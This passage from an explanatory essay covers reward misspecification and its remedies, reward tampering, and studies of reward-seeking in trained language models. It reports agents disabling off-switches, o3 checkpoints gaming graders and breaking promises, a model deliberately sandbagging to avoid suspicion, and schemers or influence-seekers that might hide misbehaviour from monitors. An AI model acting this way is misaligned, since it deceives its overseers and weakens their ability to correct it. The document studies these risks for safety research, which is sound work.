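Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a proxy contains, there is some proxy of that size and some level of optimisation pressure that together do better than the contemporary value. The limited agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policies),

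where λ sets the optimisation pressure. The starting policies are those that look best to someone with no information, each with equal probability. The result requires that some of them may turn out better than others in the actual environment.

Suppose a robot has to paint a fence white or green, and its owner is equally likely to want either. If the right colour is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, an uninformed choice is worth 0.5 on average. A proxy that favours the right colour 60% of the time contains only about 0.03 bits of information. If it gives its favourite a reward of 1 and the other colour 0, a robot with λ = 1 paints the favoured colour about 73% of the time. Its expected result is then

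0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55.

The improvement is small, and the theorem proves only that it exists, without giving its size or a way to find the right λ. The KL divergence in this formula is infinite for any policy outside the starting set, so the agent can choose only among policies that already looked best beforehand. This would prevent it from discovering an unusual cure for cancer.

### Changing the objective along the way

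Developers can change the objective over time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off.

This doesn't help against the worst possible agent, which might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned good to gain a tiny amount of a mentioned one before anyone could react. Only switching it off immediately would guarantee no loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from unmentioned goods only what it needs for the goods in its objective.

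The person should choose the goods with the highest sensitivity, which is how much true utility rises per unit of shared resources spent on them. Suppose the crops have 2 units of water and the village has 8. The crops' sensitivity is 1/2 and the village's is 1/8, so she tells the program to maximise ln a, the utility from the crops' water. She stops it when each has 5 units, because the sensitivities are then equal. True utility has risen from 2.77 to 3.22.

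The agent must also act slowly enough for the person to stop it in time. If the program moves 1 unit between inspections, she can stop it at the even split. If it moves 7 units, her next inspection finds 9 units on the crops and 1 in the village. True utility has then fallen to 2.20, which is worse than if she had never switched the program on.

The evidence from trained agents is mixed. In Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, lasting failures occurred only when no fresh comparisons were added, but regular updates did not stop one language model from over-optimising its proxy.

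People also have to remain able to change the objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people often deliberately sign incomplete contracts, expecting to renegotiate them later. During renegotiation, one party may hold out for a better deal. An AI system that can plan around its developers may have a similar incentive to withhold information so that they don't change its objective.

### Taking the whole state into account

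Another remedy lets the objective refer to every good, including those the developers have not valued. The agent then improves the goods its proxy values and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent holds the other goods exactly constant, and the proxy correctly values the remaining goods given those constant levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

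If the crops have 2 units of water, the village has 5 and 3 are going to waste, the program can give those 3 to the crops and raise true utility from 2.30 to 3.22. But if the village has 8, the program can't do anything, because all the water is in use.

Combining this rule with regular updates solves that problem. At each step, the person gives the agent the most and the least sensitive goods and tells it to hold everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state if sensitivities behave regularly and the assumptions of both remedies hold. The hardest assumption to meet is that the agent can recognise and preserve many goods that nobody has listed.

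Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a less demanding version based on the economists' idea of selling the firm to the agent. A program that tags photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly according to how the whole company does, including its revenue and any bad publicity. An offensive tag would then lower the program's reward even if its developers had not anticipated that mistake. This accounts for many more goods at once, but only those that affect the company's results.

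### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also limit how far an agent's behaviour may move from a policy they already trust. They often do this with language models by penalising divergence from the original model during training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a version with a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe the method, which is called occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). The agent maximises

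(expected proxy reward) − λ√χ².

To find χ², we compare how often the agent and the trusted policy take each action in each situation. We square each difference, divide the square by the trusted policy's frequency and add up the results. Suppose the trusted policy is that of a careful driver who spends 1% of her time overtaking. If the agent overtakes 2% of the time, √χ² is 0.1. If it overtakes half the time, √χ² is 4.9, so the penalty is almost 50 times as large.

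The penalty's strength, λ, is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. If r is 1, the proxy is as good as the true reward in familiar situations and there is no penalty. The method needs a trusted policy that is already acceptable, and good estimates of r and of how far the agent has moved from that policy.

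### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues go further by training the agent for the worst case among all reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy. Any such function splits into a part that matches the proxy and a part unrelated to it. In the worst case, the unrelated part penalises exactly the changes in behaviour that the proxy does not account for.

They prove that the agent's true reward exceeds the trusted policy's by at least

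r m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is how far the agent's average proxy reward exceeds the trusted policy's, and the formula expresses all rewards in standard deviations under the trusted policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and m is 2. If χ² is 5, the guarantee is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent must be better than the trusted policy. If χ² is 13, the guarantee is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so the agent may be considerably worse. The proxy score is the same in both cases, but in the second the proxy explains less of the change in the agent's behaviour.

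The guarantee also requires that the agent never does anything the trusted policy never does, because a correlation measured on familiar behaviour gives no evidence about unfamiliar behaviour, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. This requirement rules out most of the new strategies people might want a highly capable agent for.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods in five settings. The next table gives the true reward, which the agents never saw in training.

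| Setting | Trusted policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model answers | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

The worst-case method improved on the trusted policy in all five settings. ORPO scored higher than the worst-case method in three of them, but it did worse than the trusted policy in the pandemic setting, where the proxy left out the political damage from the agent's decisions. Part of the reason may be that ORPO's estimate of how far its behaviour had moved from the trusted policy was too low. When the researchers gave the component that makes this estimate more thorough training, ORPO scored −11.1.

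The guarantees were weak. The worst-case method's guarantee was negative in every setting, while a copy of the trusted policy would have a guarantee of 0. The method did better than its guarantee because the true rewards were not the worst possible.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known goods. In the pandemic setting it earned −9.9, the best result. It guaranteed an improvement of 0.65 standard deviations if only the goods in the proxy mattered, but the guarantee fell to −0.17 when the researchers added the political cost. So even a method designed for the worst case can miss a good that its designers did not list.

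Choosing r is also difficult, because nobody can measure a correlation with a reward they cannot observe. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best guarantee. In the traffic setting, the worst-case method beat the trusted policy when r was 0.3 or 0.4, but did worse at all the other values they tried from 0.1 to 0.8.

### Penalising changes in ability

The remaining remedy requires only an action that amounts to doing nothing, rather than a list of goods or a trusted policy. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, observe that many kinds of damage make it harder to achieve almost any goal. Breaking a factory's equipment, for instance, makes it harder to manufacture any product. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one once its developers have corrected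 its objective.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that function as well as possible. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing. This is close to penalising changes in power, understood as average attainable value.

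Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing it could collect 10 from the first and 6 from the second. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck, would reduce the 10 to 4. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/(10 + 6), or about 0.25. Seizing extra resources that raised the 10 to 16 would incur the same penalty.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because otherwise the agent could resist correction without being penalised. If its developers are about to switch it off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch then increases its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

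*Conservative Agency* tests this in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full method avoided all three side effects. It also passed two tests for perverse incentives, such as the incentive to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then put it back to be smashed. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

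The successful agent had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version without such a model disabled the off-switch, because it compared disabling the switch with doing nothing only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount rate is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 instead of 250.

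In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which agents can disturb patterns of living cells. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. With the default settings, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an ordinary agent and caused just over half the side effects. In the only task where new cells kept appearing at random, it earned 11% more reward than the ordinary agent and caused 61% less damage, but in another task it avoided only a quarter of the damage. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

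The remedy assumes that doing nothing is safe, which would not be true for a program driving a car on a motorway. It also assumes that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. The SafeLife results support this for the damage measured, but *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the penalty concerns the agent's own abilities. An action that ruins someone else's plans may leave those abilities unchanged. Other researchers have proposed rewarding an agent for increasing what a person nearby can do.

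*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. The method increases the penalty after each observed failure and relaxes it after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of failures near a chosen target. It requires a safe fallback action and failures that people can notice and survive, so it offers little protection against a single irreversible mistake.

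No general penalty on side effects can separate the changes people would accept from those they wouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that carries boxes across a room and finds a vase in its way. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows the customs and laws that fill the gaps in contracts. She would also know to knock it over if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment and she had no time to go around. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult such norms, which vary too much between places and situations for anyone to write them all into an objective.

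## Do trained agents come to pursue the reward signal itself?

Better proxies, penalties and regular updates all change the reward that an agent receives. An agent that pursues only high reward could also take control of whatever produces the reward. The formal theory of reinforcement learning rules this out by assuming that the agent cannot alter the source of its reward, but a real sensor or grading program is part of the agent's environment, so the agent may be able to tamper with it.

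In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an agent would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Their idealised agents had unlimited computing power and always chose the action with the best expected result.

Suppose a can-collecting robot gets its reward from a camera above the recycling bin, which adds 1 whenever it registers a falling can. In a day, the robot can earn 200 by collecting cans or 86,400 by playing the camera a video in which a can falls every second, so it will play the video if it maximises reward.

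Ring and Orseau compared this kind of agent with three others. An agent that pursues a goal but judges success from its observations can use the box to make the goal look achieved. An agent that tries to predict its next observation can use the box to make every observation the same. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about the world has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

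They also considered a world that can alter the agent's program. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. Once the video is playing, the robot can't increase its reward any further, so it only has to make sure that nobody stops it.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, replied in 2012 that these problems arise from defining utility directly on what the agent observes. He proposed that the agent instead use its observations to infer a model of the world, then calculate utility from that model. The robot would count the cans that its model places in the bin, not the cans that the camera reports.

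When this robot evaluates the plan of playing the video, its model predicts that the camera will report 86,400 cans and that the bin will contain none. The plan therefore has a utility of 0, while putting cans in the bin has a utility of 200. The video would also stop the robot from seeing what was happening around the bin, so it has a reason to keep the camera clear. Hibbard showed that, under the usual assumptions, such an agent will not choose to change its utility function either.

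It is hard to specify what counts as a can because the agent learns its model, so its designer cannot identify in advance the part that will represent cans. She has to write a description and rely on it to match the right structure in whatever model the agent forms. Hibbard acknowledged that this approach relies on assumptions about the environment and would not work in an arbitrary one, though he expected it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

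The description is also a proxy. If it fits any light metal cylinder, the robot could fill the bin with rolls of foil. An accurate model would not prevent this, because the rolls would fit the description.

### Reward shapes a policy without having to become its goal

Hibbard, like Ring and Orseau, started from an agent designed to maximise something. Developers train a language model rather than writing a goal into it, and reward affects the model by changing its parameters. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking and optimal policies, argued in 2022 that reward therefore need not become the trained agent's goal.

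In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the change in the parameters θ after an action is

Δθ ∝ G × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the discounted total of the rewards that follow the action, and a larger G produces a larger change. But G is part of the training rule and need not be among the robot's inputs, so the robot can become very good at earning reward without representing it.

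*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a version of Turner's example, in which a robot may acquire a routine for grabbing any trash that appears near the centre of its visual field. Past rewards explain why the robot has this routine, but the sight of trash triggers it.

Training also strengthens only the actions an agent tries. If the robot never plays the video during training, it is never rewarded for doing so, and training doesn't make it more likely to play the video. If it has come to care about clean floors, it may avoid playing the video because it foresees that doing so would make it care about videos instead. Turner thought capable agents would probably value reward to some extent, but that it would not be their main motive.

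The blog post *Physics of RL* observes that, in the extreme case, a model could get perfect scores by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a model would not represent or pursue reward.

Turner's argument shows that a trained agent can earn reward without pursuing it, but some agents may still pursue it. A language model trained on a great deal of text about machine learning can infer that its answer will be scored, guess what will score well, and aim for a high score. Whether training makes it do this is an empirical question.

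### Models that reason about their graders

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of what its grader is like and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of misalignment.

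Researchers studied checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. This training used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Another model added irrelevant code to its program because a file called grader.py checked for it.

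Højmark and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking. Across their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So the models sometimes took such actions without mentioning the grader.

Other developers have seen similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also looked inside Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently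 and earned less reward in training.

This is good evidence that models represent their graders, but weaker evidence about how much they aim to satisfy those graders. A model can reason about a grader without that reasoning affecting its actions, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it goes on to do.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues could have stated the new belief in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that, so an observer judging from its behaviour alone would have mistaken it for a loyal assistant.

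They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents that take some fact for granted. One script for an instructional video, for example, explains that OpenAI's graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise. A list comprehension is a way of building a list in the programming language Python that is more compact than a for-loop. The researchers generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described only what was preferred or rewarded, never an AI system acting on it, because the model might otherwise have simply copied that system.

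If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and then uses more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please the users. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When documents described a European law in favour of comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted comprehensions.

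The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other authority prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other authority prefers f),

where f is a feature such as using comprehensions, and R is how often the copy's answers have that feature. A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

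To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published parameters, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The method therefore does not find reward-seeking in every model.

### What happened to o3

The researchers measured the gap for three coding-style choices: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to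 the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

The team also tested honesty, because coding style is a matter of taste. A model promises its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot complete its task without it. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse. The first three rows of the table show what models with a single simple motive would do.

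| Model | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Follows only the leadership | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| Always keeps promises | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 |

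The late checkpoint behaved much more like a model that follows only the grader, and its reasoning often made the choice explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports the same pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

A small change in percentage points near 0% or 100% can be a large change in odds, so Højmark and colleagues report their coding results in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A rise from 50% to 91% multiplies the odds by about ten, and so does a rise from 98% to 99.8%. On this scale, the gap in broken promises is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

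The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read the documents. Documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed this, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The experiment therefore made a model that usually broke its promise keep it, by convincing the model that the grader would approve, but did not make an honest model dishonest. A developer who tested the copy that had read about the honesty-rewarding grader might have concluded that it was honest.

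### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for a higher reward. Højmark and colleagues found that its average gap in favour of the grader, measured on comprehensions, was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, which Redwood had trained in the same way but thought had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

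The result is informative because reward hacking does not require reward-seeking. A model may mark difficult tests as "skip" out of fixed habit, without thinking about why this raises its score. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave perfectly if it believes that good behaviour earns reward. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had evidently learned more than a habit, since its choice between two harmless coding styles also came to depend on the grader.

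### How strong is this evidence?

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. A model might think about graders when it writes code, where passing tests has always earned reward, but not when it chats. Even among the coding tasks, the upward trend was stronger in some than in others.

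The documents might be biased. If those about the grader were more persuasive, a model could follow them without being a reward-seeker. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but could not rule out every difference. Such bias would not easily explain why the gap grew, because all the checkpoints learned from the same kind of documents. Models also failed to recall the new beliefs in some environments, which would tend to make the gap too small.

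It is less clear whether other models show the same trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This is not a strong reason to doubt the o3 results, because it was one person's course project and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways. But it does suggest that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

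The o3 results are compatible with Turner's claim that reward need not become a goal, but they count against assuming that it won't. They also differ from the delusion box, since a model that writes comprehensions because they score well with the grader is still doing its work, whereas the robot with the video has stopped. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take control of the reward process. In some of their tests, the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of samples.

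A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* distinguishes three ways an AI health coach could act if its reward came from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It could set the reward signal to its maximum, as Ring and Orseau's agent would, leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise all day, or suggest sensible routines, as its designer hoped. The post's author replied that even the sensible coach might be a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker is defined by thinking about the grading process and aiming to satisfy it. Good behaviour in training therefore can't show that a model is not seeking reward.

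### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Even if a model can succeed without thinking about reward, training may make it start. *Physics of RL* suggests that this depends on how many different tasks the model has to learn. Trying to satisfy the grader can work in all of them, while a trick for one task may be useless in the next.

A stripped-down calculation shows how this could happen. In each attempt at a task, suppose that a model reasons about reward with probability p and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. Let a be its average reward when it reasons about reward, and b its average reward when it does not. Its overall average is

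J = pa + (1 − p)b,

and training that follows the gradient of J raises the log-odds of p at a rate of

p(1 − p)(a − b).

Reasoning about reward becomes more common during training as long as the model gets more reward with it than without it. The increase is slow while such reasoning is rare, because training can only strengthen what the model tries. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task itself, and the increase stops once it gets as much reward without reasoning about reward as with it.

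If p starts at 1% and a − b is 0.2, p takes about 540 units of time to reach 50%. If task-specific skill catches up after 100 units, reward-seeking remains rare. Now suppose the model trains in n environments at once, and that reasoning about reward carries over fully between them while task-specific skills do not carry over at all. Then p's log-odds rise n times as fast, but each task-specific skill still needs 100 units to catch up. With six environments, p passes 50% before task-specific skills catch up. If p starts at 0.1%, this takes 51 environments.

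*Physics of RL* simulates a fuller model in which both strategies improve with practice and can partly transfer between environments. Reward-seeking can then win without an initial advantage if it improves quickly enough. In these simulations, the lower the initial probability of reward-seeking, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities.

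These results depend on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as other skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds. It also assumes that getting better at a task does not help a model reasoning about reward, although a good programmer is surely better at pleasing a grader of programs. Dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Another reader points out that arithmetic also works across many environments without being reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general skills of every kind, including ones that developers want.

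The tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning also affect what the training amplifies. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In the calculation above, reducing p from 1% to 0.1% had the same effect as making the training about nine times less varied.

Researchers are beginning to replace such toy models with measurements. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training pipelines. They aim to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

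If varied training does favour reward-seeking, developers will find it unusually hard to remove. When an agent had learned to run to the end of a level instead of to the coin, putting the coin in different places taught it the intended goal. A reward-seeker given the same training would notice that reaching the coin now earned reward and would go to the coin, but its aim would still be reward. Højmark and colleagues expect training against bad behaviour to have the same problem, because a reward-seeker may learn only that the grader penalises that behaviour in that setting.

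### Other aims that score equally well

If reward-seeking spreads because it is a single aim that does well everywhere, other aims could spread for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward has no special status among them. It uses "fitness-seekers" for models that want to do well in the selection process that training amounts to, or want something closely tied to doing well in it. They might want any of the following:

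- a high reward for the whole episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward;
- a high return on the current action, which is the discounted total of the rewards that follow it;
- influence, in the sense of being the version of the model that survives training and gets put to work.

Developers of language models often give a single reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then has the same return, so a model that cares about each action separately behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. A model that wants influence will usually aim for a high reward too, because training eliminates models that score badly. Developers therefore cannot tell from the reward record which of these models they have.

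Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, which want to survive training to pursue some further goal afterwards. A schemer has to keep reasoning that reward is useful for its goal and checking whether this is still true. That reasoning never improves its score during training, so training might remove it and turn the schemer into a fitness-seeker. A model might also have several narrower motives that together produce high scores, rather than a single aim, which is closer to what Turner described.

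These differences affect what a model might do with more power. An agent that cares about reward for the current episode has little time to seize control if the episode ends when it has written one program, but more if it regards a year of work as a single episode. An agent that cares only about the return on one action could hardly carry out a takeover alone. Redwood Research finds this only slightly reassuring, because such agents might still cooperate across separate actions.

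Developers sometimes have one copy of a model watch another for misbehaviour, and an agent that seeks only its own reward can be useful in this role. It gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, and it risks a low score if someone finds out. An agent that seeks influence might hide the misbehaviour, because reporting it could lead the developers to withdraw the model, including the copy that reported it.

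### When nobody is grading

A model may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing its goals. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both cases, and their measurement can't distinguish them, because either kind of model will follow its grader. The two kinds should behave differently when there is no grader.

| Why the model does well in training | What to expect when no grader is present |
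|---|---|
| It wants what its developers intend | It continues as before |
| It has habits that earned reward | It continues where the situation is familiar |
| It wants reward for its own sake | Unclear, because there is no reward to pursue |
| It wants reward as a means to another goal | It stops trying to satisfy graders and pursues the other goal |

The behaviour of a model that wants reward for its own sake depends on what it does when it is unsure whether it is being graded. It might always act as if it is still in training, however unlikely this seems. Redwood Research notes that training could favour this policy, since a model that stops pursuing reward whenever it thinks nobody is grading will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. This pressure may be weak, though, if the model becomes more confident after training that it has left training than it ever was during training. Alternatively,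 the model might give reward less weight the less likely it thinks grading is, and its other motives would then decide what it does, for better or worse. *Physics of RL* mentions a more benign possibility, in which the model tries to do what a good grader would reward if there were one.

A model that wants reward as a means to other goals has a clearer reason to change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues observe that such a model need not satisfy graders that can no longer affect anything it cares about. To use reward this way, a model has to think about how its actions affect its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 did this without prompting. It sometimes reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In these examples, the model seemed to believe it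 was protecting the goals its developers wanted. The same reasoning could help another model protect goals its developers would reject.

Redwood Research discusses an experiment called an honest test, which might tell some of these models apart. Developers put a model in an isolated container, give it control over its own weights and training process, and tell it truthfully what they have done. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then decide not to use it. A model that wants influence, or wants to survive to pursue some other goal, should decline the reward to avoid revealing its goals.

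The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the model has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Training against models that take the reward makes the test less reliable, because a reward-seeker can pass the next one by learning to distrust the offer. A model that leaves the reward alone may have no interest in reward, may be protecting something it wants more, or may not believe the developers.

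## Can an AI system's utility function be read from the choices it states?

The experiments on o3 tested for one suspected motive, reward. Researchers can also start without suspecting a particular motive, by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looking for a utility function that fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that large models have coherent value systems, including some values their developers would not want.

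### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The study used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak, a horse or $500,000, or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter.

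Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers first asked about a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then focused on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had rarely come up.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which a fixed utility for each outcome cannot represent. Mazeika and colleagues used a method that *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces to L. L. Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. An outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability that it picks x over y is then

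P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and a variance of 0.20, and the kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16. The means differ by 0.6, and the square root is also 0.6. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84, the model should pick the horse 84% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the answers. The formula that developers use to learn rewards from pairs of clips is a close relative, with a slightly different curve in place of Φ.

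### A consistent ranking

If a model chose at random, its choices among any three outcomes would form a circle a quarter of the time, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, from 2024, this happened less than 1% of the time. Larger models also answered more decisively, and their fitted utilities better predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of software engineering work. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these versions, so the ranking did not depend on one wording. In larger models, a simple formula could recover the utilities from the network's internal activity. When the researchers asked open questions, such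 as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

However, consistency alone does not show that a model cares about anything. A program that always picks the longer sentence never makes circular choices, and a utility function equal to sentence length predicts its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but forced choices hide any preferential gaps.

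### A scale made of noise

The distances between utilities come from how often a model's answers vary. If every mean and standard deviation doubled, all the probabilities in the formula would stay the same, so the amount of noise in the choices sets the unit of utility. Unlike the diner, whose dollars measured what she would give up for a topping, the models here give up nothing.

Someone who always prefers $1 to nothing also always prefers $1 million to nothing, so these two preferences cannot show that she values the million more. An observer can place the two sums on a utility scale only by finding pairs of outcomes between which her choice varies, and linking those comparisons in a chain from $1 to $1 million.

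Developers can make a model's answers more or less variable with a setting called temperature. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of over 0.99 between the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures. This suggests that temperature has little effect on the relative positions of the outcomes. The unit could still change with temperature, because the correlation would be the same if a lower temperature doubled every gap between utilities.

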